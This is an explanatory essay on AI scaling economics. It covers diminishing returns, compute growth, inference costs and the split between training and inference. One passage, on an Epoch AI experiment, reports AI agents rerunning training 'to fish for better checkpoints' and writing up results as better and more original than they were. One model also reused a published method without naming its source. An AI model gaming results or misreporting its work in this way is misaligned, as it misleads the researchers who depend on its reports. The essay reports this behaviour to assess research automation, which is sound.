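Each of these four upgrades doubles the length of task the model can manage, and together they take it from almost never finishing the 100-step task to finishing it more than three-quarters of the time. A test that asked for only one step at a time would show scores rising from 96% to 98%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.75%, and someone reading them might reasonably conclude that progress was levelling off.

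Returns to compute still diminish. If errors per step fall in proportion to the reducible loss, each row of the table requires 91 times the compute of the row above. Fogelson and colleagues use growth rates of 4.1 times a year for frontier training compute and 2.8 times a year for algorithmic efficiency, which together multiply effective compute by about 11.5 a year. At that pace, a 91-fold increase takes 22 months, but METR's time horizons have been doubling in seven months or less. The scaling law for pretraining therefore explains only part of this growth. Either errors on real tasks fell much faster than the loss, or something other than pretraining produced much of the improvement.

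Sinha and colleagues' experiments suggest that both may be true. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers, then gave them words from it and asked for a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the accuracy of even the best model in the initial experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although they did about equally well on the first step.

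The assumption that steps are independent also failed for these models. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Letting the models reason before answering fixed this, but making them bigger did not. Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps they could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four without reasoning, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

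Real tasks also differ from the simple formula in a more helpful way, because a model can check its work. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of those errors would finish a 100-step task 90% of the time, rather than 37% without those fixes. Checking takes extra compute on every task, and Ord worries about this kind of per-task compute.

### The price of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

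Developers improved reasoning models both by giving them more reinforcement learning and by letting them reason for longer, which uses more inference compute. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord compares how much compute the two methods need. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Using 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times the compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the compute for reinforcement learning.

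Developers could at first afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning because they began with so little. If reinforcement learning initially costs 1% as much as pretraining, the first tenfold increase adds only 9% to the training bill, but the second nearly doubles it and the third multiplies it by 5.5. Ord concludes that further increases will soon be impractical and that most of the remaining gains will have to come from longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning on every request. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord adds that METR's well-known graph of the increasingly long tasks AI can complete leaves out what the work costs.

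The best reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It accepts much of Ord's argument, including the point that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but objects that Ord looked at each model when it was new and most expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. In February, Epoch AI roughly estimated that the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In September, its *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) put the factor at about 13.

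Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to infer the scale, and the charts contain few points. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning at the time of o1, when it was still a small part of the total cost.

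Ord is probably right that customers will pay for a lot of inference to get what only the newest model can do, and Epoch AI is probably right that the same work will cost a fraction as much a year later. By then a newer model will have its own expensive abilities, so total demand for inference won't necessarily fall. The 10,000-fold figure is much too uncertain to base a hardware order on. Frontier models kept improving through 2026 at about their earlier rate, so affordable gains don't seem to have ended, although test scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

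Even if Ord's ratio is exactly right, extra reinforcement learning can cost less than extra inference for a popular model. By his ratio, ten times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same improvement as 3.2 times as much inference. For a developer that spends $1 billion on reinforcement learning and $10 billion a year on serving customers, the extra training would cost $9 billion once, while the extra inference would cost $22 billion every year.

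### A wall at 95%?

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) makes the most direct claim that the formulas predict a plateau. It fits an S-shaped curve to models' training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The curve reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations, roughly the amount Shukla attributes to Claude 4.1, and then flattens towards 95%. From there, Shukla concludes, each tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points. Shukla advises investors to stop counting on bigger models and to look for companies that make better use of the ones they have.

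The fit itself is weak. The curve rests on two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. It uses an exponent of 0.34 for compute, but in the Chinchilla law that is the exponent for model size. The exponent for compute is about 0.15, so the curve flattens too soon. Some of the paper's numbers also conflict. It gives the gain from a tenfold increase in compute as about 12 points at 10^25 operations, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. Adding up all the gains along that path takes the score from 90% to above 99%, past the supposed limit of 95%. The headline figure of 1 to 2 points applies only to runs about 25 to 90 times as large as Claude 4.1's.

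Still, a gain of 1 to 2 points may be roughly right. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple link between loss and test scores, in which a model answers correctly only if it gets every token of the answer right. Its accuracy is then e^(−x), where x is proportional to the reducible loss. Under the Chinchilla law, ten times the compute multiplies x by 0.70. A model that starts at 90% accuracy would gain 2.9 points from the first tenfold increase, 2.1 from the second and 1.5 from the third.

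In this calculation, each tenfold increase cuts the reducible error by 30%, and there is no point at which improvement stops. The gains in points shrink only because few points are left to win, as on FrontierMath Tier 4. On a harder test, where the same model scores 20%, the first tenfold increase would add 12 points. Nearly all of Shukla's result therefore comes from choosing a test on which the best models were already close to the maximum score.

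The cap does matter to some buyers. If a customer's work is about as hard as MMLU-Pro and 90% is good enough, a model that scores 93% is worth little extra, so the customer is unlikely to pay for ten times the compute.

### Two pictures of the same gap

Fogelson and colleagues argue more generally that the choice of measure can determine the answer before anyone collects data. They compare a rich developer, which spends more on training compute every year, with a poor one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. Using growth rates from earlier studies, they estimate that effective compute grows by a factor of about 11.4 a year for the rich developer and about 3.8 for the poor one. The poor developer therefore follows the same path at 55% of the speed, and its model after ten years matches the rich developer's after five and a half.

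To show what this does to different measures, they start both developers at GPT-4 in March 2023 and assume that the rich one's time horizon doubles every seven months. Their equations give these results:

| Years after March 2023 | Rich developer's time horizon | Poor developer's time horizon | Gap in success rate on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 22 points |
| 5 | 38 hours | 2.6 hours | 26 points |
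| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 3 points |

Measured by success on one-hour tasks, the poor developer has almost caught up after ten years. In time horizon it is further behind than ever, since the rich developer's model can do what would take a person about seven working years and its own can do less than two working weeks. Each row describes the same two models. (These are illustrations and not forecasts.)

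If a measure has an upper limit, as a percentage does, the gap between the two developers must eventually shrink to nothing because both approach that limit. For a measure without a limit, the gap lasts unless the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Even closely related measures can differ in this way, since an error rate can't go below zero but the number of times it has halved can rise forever.

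The best chess engines may keep surpassing one another indefinitely, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants an opponent they can't beat has no use for a better engine. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right. As the success rate nears 100%, that engineer will see less and less difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible and will keep noticing the difference.

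A developer's income from further training depends on how many of its customers resemble the second engineer. Benchmarks can't show how many do, which is why Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important" measure. Income also depends on competition. If a contract goes to whichever model is best, the rich developer can keep winning contracts with a lead of a tenth of a point.

The argument assumes that algorithmic improvements spread to everyone. A company that keeps its methods secret would keep its lead longer, though on measures with a ceiling the poor developer still catches up eventually as long as it makes some progress. The rich developer has to triple its spending on compute every year, which it can do only while revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

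## Can compute and new methods grow fast enough to offset diminishing returns?

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, halving a model's reducible error takes about 91 times as much compute. Progress can continue at the old pace if effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic efficiency, grows fast enough to meet that requirement, and so far it has. Fogelson and colleagues use growth rates of 4.1 times a year for training compute and 2.8 times a year for algorithmic efficiency. Together, these rates produce a 91-fold increase in effective compute in 22 months. Whether progress slows depends largely on how long both rates can last.

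### How fast compute has grown

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed how much power its data centres can draw. The figure was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year while its power capacity tripled, because newer chips do more work per watt. Its compute grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs to 1.7 million in those two years.

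The world's stock of AI compute grew more slowly, roughly tripling in 2025. By the end of that year chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. The table sets that total beside the estimates for the five largest developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
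|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five together had about 38% of the world's running AI compute. If chips take six months to go from sale to operation instead of three, the world total falls to 12 million and the five's share rises to about half. Smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see on social media probably use much of the rest.

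The leading developers have therefore increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of what it builds. Epoch AI gives an example of how soon this could end. Two firms together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five.

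| Years from the start | Share if world compute grows 3× a year | Share if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | over 100% |

The right-hand column may be closer to what will happen. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch also found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

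The fourfold growth assumed for the two firms still looks reasonable. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The same money normally buys more compute each year, but GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

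### When there is no more share to take

A developer that already uses most of the world's AI compute can't expand its compute faster than the industry does for long. The industry's growth depends on capital spending, which Epoch AI expected to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. This spending already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that lead the construction.

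Those companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At these rates, they could buy about 2.2 times as much compute every year. Fourfold annual growth in compute would require spending to more than double each year. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like this is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

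A developer's stock of compute would keep growing if spending levelled off, because new chips would still add to the old ones. Suppose the stock has just tripled from one unit to three and the annual budget then stays fixed. If each year's budget buys 30% more compute than the last and no chips wear out, the stock grows 1.9-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold over the next three years. For this reason, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, even if compute growth slows by then.

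OpenAI's plans imply a mild slowdown in the growth of its power capacity. It forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, capacity will have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2025, compared with about three a year in the two years before.

### How much a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute, meaning the compute used multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve only as fast as researchers can test ideas, which takes compute too. In the long run this gives

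growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute

where γ and r are constants and growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the research budget, a slowdown in compute affects both terms equally. Halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon, so a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 14.

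To check the link between compute and time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with nearly the same methods across sizes. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a slope (γ) of about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute. At the recent growth rate in effective compute of about 11.5 times a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, which is close to METR's long-run figure but much slower than the doublings since 2024.

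For the forecast, they used OpenAI's projections of its own spending on compute, as the press reported them in September 2025. In these, growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then falls. Compared with a simple continuation of the trend, the delays are:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
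| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because models still have more of the progress toward them to make when compute growth slows. The forecast also depends heavily on the shape of the trend line. The largest Llama and Qwen models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts, and allowing for this raises the forecast delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven, though two model families are weak evidence for choosing between those figures.

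The model's main weakness is that it treats experimental compute as the only limit on better algorithms, so more or better researchers make no difference. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software at an increasing pace on a fixed stock of hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the forecast only for as long as no such singularity occurs. When they added human staff to the model, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year, and a workforce of AI researchers could grow far faster.

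The time it takes to halve the reducible error depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does. The next table gives that time under both assumptions, using the Chinchilla law and the growth rates at the start of this section. In the middle column, algorithms keep improving 2.8-fold a year regardless of compute growth. In the last column, their improvement slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

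| Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithms unaffected | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 22 months | 22 months |
| 2.5× | 28 months | 34 months |
| 1.5× | 38 months | 77 months |
| none | 53 months | longer each time |

If compute growth fell to 2.5 times a year, roughly the current rate for the industry as a whole, the slowdown would be noticeable but hardly a plateau in either case. Progress would come close to a plateau only if compute nearly stopped growing and algorithmic progress slowed sharply as a result.

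### Text, electricity and chips

The supply of text, as well as money, could limit scaling. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, Epoch AI estimates that the stock of public text is 300 trillion tokens and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Training text should grow about as fast as model size, so if training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, developers need about twice as much text each year. A stock twice as large would therefore last only one more year. This is strong evidence that pretraining on human writing will slow, though reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers doesn't draw on that stock.

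Electricity limits where and when developers can build, mostly because they must wait for grid connections. At OpenAI's ratio of power to compute, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would need about 17 gigawatts. Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI's total capacity has grown faster, so a developer growing at OpenAI's rate needs more sites as well as larger ones.

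In 2025, chip production was limited by shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor in one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Factories could make enough of the processors themselves. Output has since grown quickly, at least for some designs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with combined compute equivalent to 2 million H100s. That was twice the previous quarter's compute and more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025. One supplier's quarter is weak evidence of the industry's long-run growth rate, but such a large increase would be unlikely if a shortage were already severely limiting growth.

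### Getting more from each chip

Developers can also make the same hardware go further. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that they have to. He reads the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work that a standard version of the model would take. The energy it costs to do that work is

energy = logical compute / efficiency

Efficiency here covers better chips, less precise arithmetic, designs that use only part of the model at a time, and software that keeps chips busy. If it doubles b times a year and the developer's yearly budget of power stays constant, the compute accumulated after t years, relative to the first year's, is

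C(t)/C(0) = 1 + (2^(bt) − 1) / (b ln 2)

The reducible error falls as this quantity raised to a small negative power. With the Chinchilla law's exponent of about 0.15, ten years give these results:

| Efficiency doubles every | Compute after ten years | Reducible error left |
|---|---|---|
| never | 11× | 69% |
| 2 years | 90× | 50% |
| 16 months | 350× | 41% |
| 8 months | 31,500× | 20% |

Moore's law is the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Algorithms have improved faster. The efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled every sixteen months from 2012 to 2019, and that of language model algorithms grows about 2.8 times a year, which means it doubles about every eight months.

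The formula adds up every year's compute as though it all went into one model, which overstates progress in the case without efficiency doublings. A developer with a fixed budget and no efficiency gains could train a larger model each year only by making each training run longer than the last. Lu's title also overstates his argument. Efficiency doublings are necessary only if budgets stop growing, and larger budgets have paid for much of the progress so far. But if spending does level off around the end of the decade, further progress will depend almost entirely on efficiency, as Lu argues.

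Past growth gives reasonable grounds for optimism, though the rates are uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues infer from METR's data that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Hardware's usefulness can also grow faster than its raw computing power. Epoch AI found that in the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold.

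There is less evidence that algorithmic progress has sped up. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR found an acceleration in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but none in the public record of algorithmic optimization. That record includes two long-running contests, one to train a small language model quickly and one to train an image classifier, and language models had contributed to both. METR called the lack of acceleration a puzzle, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system had beaten the best known results on all five optimization problems they tried. Companies may have made faster progress in private, but outsiders can't use that possibility as evidence for either side.

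### AI doing AI research

Automating AI research could do the most to offset diminishing returns, since it would raise efficiency without waiting for new factories or power stations. Companies already use AI heavily in their research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. According to The Decoder, Anthropic stated in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction when Claude handled incremental research, though Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design its own successor without help. Heavy use shows that researchers find the tools worthwhile, but not how much faster the research goes, and Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress.

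*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on one part of a researcher's job, deciding what experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It used eight new problems in areas such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. In every attempt, the model described experiments in words and the same separate coding agent carried them out. An attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100 or 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

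Each model's score is its compute multiplier, which is 2 if the model reached in 10 GPU-hours a result that took an expert 20. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. The multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

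By contrast, leading models' scores for the quality of their finished solutions, regardless of the compute used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change in pace. Both trends can be true because late improvements are slow. Suppose an expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model that takes all 40 hours to reach 95% has a multiplier of 0.5. One that reaches 100% in that time has a multiplier of 1, so a gain of about 5% in the result doubles the multiplier.

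For a company short of chips, doubling the multiplier would be worth as much as doubling the hardware for those experiments. But these were small problems with quick, reliable scores, which real research rarely has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant on so few problems, but it was in the expected direction.

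The solutions also contained little that was new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it found no invented components, only known methods that the AIs had tuned, combined or modified. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so the test may not require them.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a method for improving a model after pretraining. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The standard for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. That method came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

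Neither model came close to the human method's gain. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. Sol also seems to have copied its improvement from earlier methods. Fable 5 did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were, so a company that relied on such agents would have to pay people to check everything.

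Newer models did better, though the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after some experiments gave discouraging results. Even Astra failed to match the original, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. However, this test covers only one invention, which might be unusually easy or hard to rediscover.

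The other direct tests have so far produced results consistent with Epoch AI's. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tests 13 models on a much broader set of 45 research tasks, each with a working baseline to improve on. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between the baseline and a theoretically perfect score. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the pretraining tasks. These percentages are hard to interpret without human results for comparison, and the perfect score may be out of reach for anyone. For instance, if a pretraining task treats zero loss as perfect, a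 model at Chinchilla's level could remove all its reducible error and still close only 13% of the gap. The change between versions is more informative: GPT-6.2 Astra scored about five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only about a month earlier.

### Which comes first

TasteVal's trend would overturn the compute-slowdown forecast if it carried over to real research. A multiplier that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, while OpenAI's hardware has grown only about fourfold. In the equations of Whitfill and colleagues, choosing experiments better has the same effect as adding experimental compute, so algorithmic progress could speed up even on a fixed number of chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI progress, the model's probability that better research judgement alone would set off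 runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and their own data on final results give little support for such an abrupt change.

The case for a slowdown in compute is stronger than the case for a slowdown in capability because it rests mostly on arithmetic. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's example, the two leading firms will have no more compute to take over from others by some point between about 2029 and 2031. After that, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if world spending on AI more than doubles every year. Capability would slow too only if algorithmic progress slowed along with compute and AI remained poor at inventing new methods for several more years. Tests from late 2026 show that AI is poor at this now, but the tested models are improving within months, and the compute limit is still about three to five years away.

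## How does belief in better models change the split between training and inference?

GPUs can switch between training and inference, so a developer has to keep deciding how to divide the ones it already has. The training share is the fraction of its compute that goes to research and training, while the rest serves customers. A developer has reason to raise this share if it expects better models and to lower it if it expects a plateau, but customers and rivals also affect the split, sometimes more than the developer's own beliefs.

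### Amodei's model

In February 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Patel a simplified account of how an AI company could make money. The company pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of this serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains new models. That leaves a profit of $50 billion. Amodei stressed that these round numbers were illustrative and not Anthropic's own.

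Since the company buys its hardware in advance, the spare chips go to research if customers use less than it expected. If they use more, research has to make do with fewer. So a developer can have a target for the split, Amodei said, but demand determines the actual one. At his rate of $3 of revenue for each dollar of inference, the possible outcomes include these:

| Compute that customers use | Compute left for training | Revenue | Profit after paying for compute |
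|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

Weak demand therefore means less profit but more compute for the next model. Overestimating demand by enough could bankrupt the company, as Amodei also warned, but after a smaller mistake the spare chips speed up research. Amodei said the company would be unprofitable if customers used less than $50 billion of compute. By his figures it would break even at $33 billion, although he may have been allowing for staff and other costs.

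In this model, revenue covers the compute bill as long as the training share is smaller than the gross margin on inference, the fraction of revenue left after paying for inference. Amodei's example has a margin of two-thirds, but real margins can be much lower. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference compute from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship. That is a margin of one-third, and a company with that margin would lose money if it gave half its compute to training.

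Developers have more control over the split than Amodei's account implies. They can free up compute for training by raising prices or limiting how much customers use, and they can rent more at a premium if they run short. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought about half of its compute for the third quarter of 2026 under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. But Anthropic can't be sure how long its demand will last. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for a planned share sale, that Anthropic mostly charges customers for what they use and that much of its revenue isn't covered by long-term contracts.

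### Why not put nearly everything into training?

Patel objected that a developer who expects fast progress should spend more than half its compute on training. Amodei pointed to diminishing returns, which he described as logarithmic. Raising the training share from 50% to 70% multiplies training compute by only 1.4. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, this would cut the reducible error by about 5%. At the recent growth rate of frontier training compute, a developer that kept its share at 50% would reach that amount of training compute about three months later. On Amodei's figures, the larger share would cost $60 billion a year in lost revenue.

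A developer that used all its compute for training would have no revenue, and investors and chip suppliers would stop financing it. If it used none for training, its model would soon be outdated. Amodei concluded that the sensible share for training is somewhere in between, "not 5%, not 95%", and used 50% only as a convenient example.

Logarithmic returns in capability don't have to mean logarithmic returns in money, though. Patel suggested that even a small improvement to an AI genius might be worth a great deal. If so, the developer might be right to give up the $60 billion. The best split between training and inference therefore also depends on what customers will pay for an improvement.

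### A formula for the training share

A simple formula, which is this reference's own illustration and not Amodei's, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that

revenue = k × I × T^g

where I is the compute used for inference, T is the compute used for training, and k and g are constants. The developer has a fixed total, I + T. If s is the training share, revenue is proportional to (1 − s) × s^g, which is highest when

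s = g / (1 + g)

The exponent g measures how much more the same inference hardware earns when the developer uses more training compute. If g is 1, doubling the training compute doubles those earnings, and the best training share is 50%. If g is 0.25, doubling the training compute raises earnings by 19%, and the best training share is 20%.

Two quantities determine g: how much training improves a model, and how much customers pay for the improvement. The table uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that the time horizon grows as effective training compute to the power of 0.45, and varies how much customers pay.

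| Effect of a doubled time horizon on revenue per unit of inference | g | Best training share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0% |
| 25% more | 0.14 | 13% |
| 50% more | 0.26 | 21% |
| twice as much | 0.45 | 31% |
| four times as much | 0.9 | 47% |

Training loses its value if models stop improving or if customers stop caring about the improvements. A developer could therefore be right about continued progress and still train too much. Using 50% of its hardware for training would be justified only if doubling the models' time horizon brought in more than four times the revenue from the same hardware.

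In this formula, a developer loses more revenue by training too little than by training too much. If g is really 1 but the developer thinks it is 0.25, it will choose a training share of 20% and earn 64% of the revenue it could have had. If it makes the opposite mistake and chooses a share of 50% when g is really 0.25, it will still earn 79%.

The formula leaves out competition, which can make training worthwhile for a developer even when it doesn't increase total spending on AI. Suppose 10% more training compute would let a developer take enough customers from its competitors to earn 10% more from each unit of inference hardware. Its own g would be about 1, even though the industry's customers would be paying no more in total. Every developer has the same incentive, so together they may do far more training than those customers would pay for.

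It also leaves out timing. Training costs money now, while revenue comes after the release and may not last long, since GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for only about four months. A slowdown would give each model longer to earn back its cost. The last big training run before a plateau could therefore be unusually profitable, provided rivals did not catch up and force prices down.

Finally, the formula treats inference only as a way to serve customers, but research also uses a lot of it. Even for customers, longer reasoning can substitute for a better-trained model, so Ord expects inference costs to become more important.

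### Could models become good enough?

Raffel (2026) argues in *When will language models be good enough?* that customers may stop wanting better models before developers run out of ways to make them. He borrows a comparison with aircraft from a talk by Maciej Cegłowski. When Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, it put more of its hopes in a supersonic airliner, because many people expected aircraft to keep getting faster. About sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound, but it never became an ordinary way to travel. For most people, halving the time of an Atlantic crossing was not worth the extra cost or the noise.

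Raffel thinks scaling has a similar problem, because the cost of training a model rises about fivefold a year and at some point the improvement will no longer justify it. Many uses, such as getting a taco recipe, also don't require a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. He also cites the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Claude Fable to fix a small fault in an app's interface. The model built a system for running the app and taking screenshots of it before changing two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done this better, and he would rather see developers shrink good-enough models than build bigger ones.

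The Willison story is a single anecdote, and it shows a poor match between model and task more than a lack of demand for better models. But Amodei partly agrees with the general point. He told Patel that making a chatbot smarter no longer helps the average consumer much. He sees this as a limit of chatbots and expects better models to keep opening new uses elsewhere. If he is right, g is higher for a company that sells coding agents or drug research than for one that mostly answers everyday questions.

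Even a developer whose customers were all satisfied would have some reason to keep training. If it could make a model of the same quality that needed half as much compute to run, the same chips could serve twice as many requests. Raffel's plan to shrink models would take research and training compute, though probably much less than developers use now.

The main reply to Raffel is that a developer who stops training will lose its customers to rivals. Epoch AI found that models small enough for a personal computer catch up with frontier models in less than a year, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep its market advantage with a fixed level of capability. Raffel's own evidence supports this: he points out that recent open models are already useful coding agents on modest home computers. If good-enough models soon become nearly free, a developer can't make money from one for long.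 Patel guessed that a leading company that stopped training would have about two profitable months.

Some recent evidence suggests that customers respond to relative quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slow growth partly to models that had become weaker in practice relative to competitors', especially OpenAI's. Complaints about data retention and a seasonal dip may also have contributed, and a company that grows by 45% in three months is not losing its customers overall. So falling slightly behind seems to slow growth at first, while a complete stop would lead to the much larger losses that Patel imagines.

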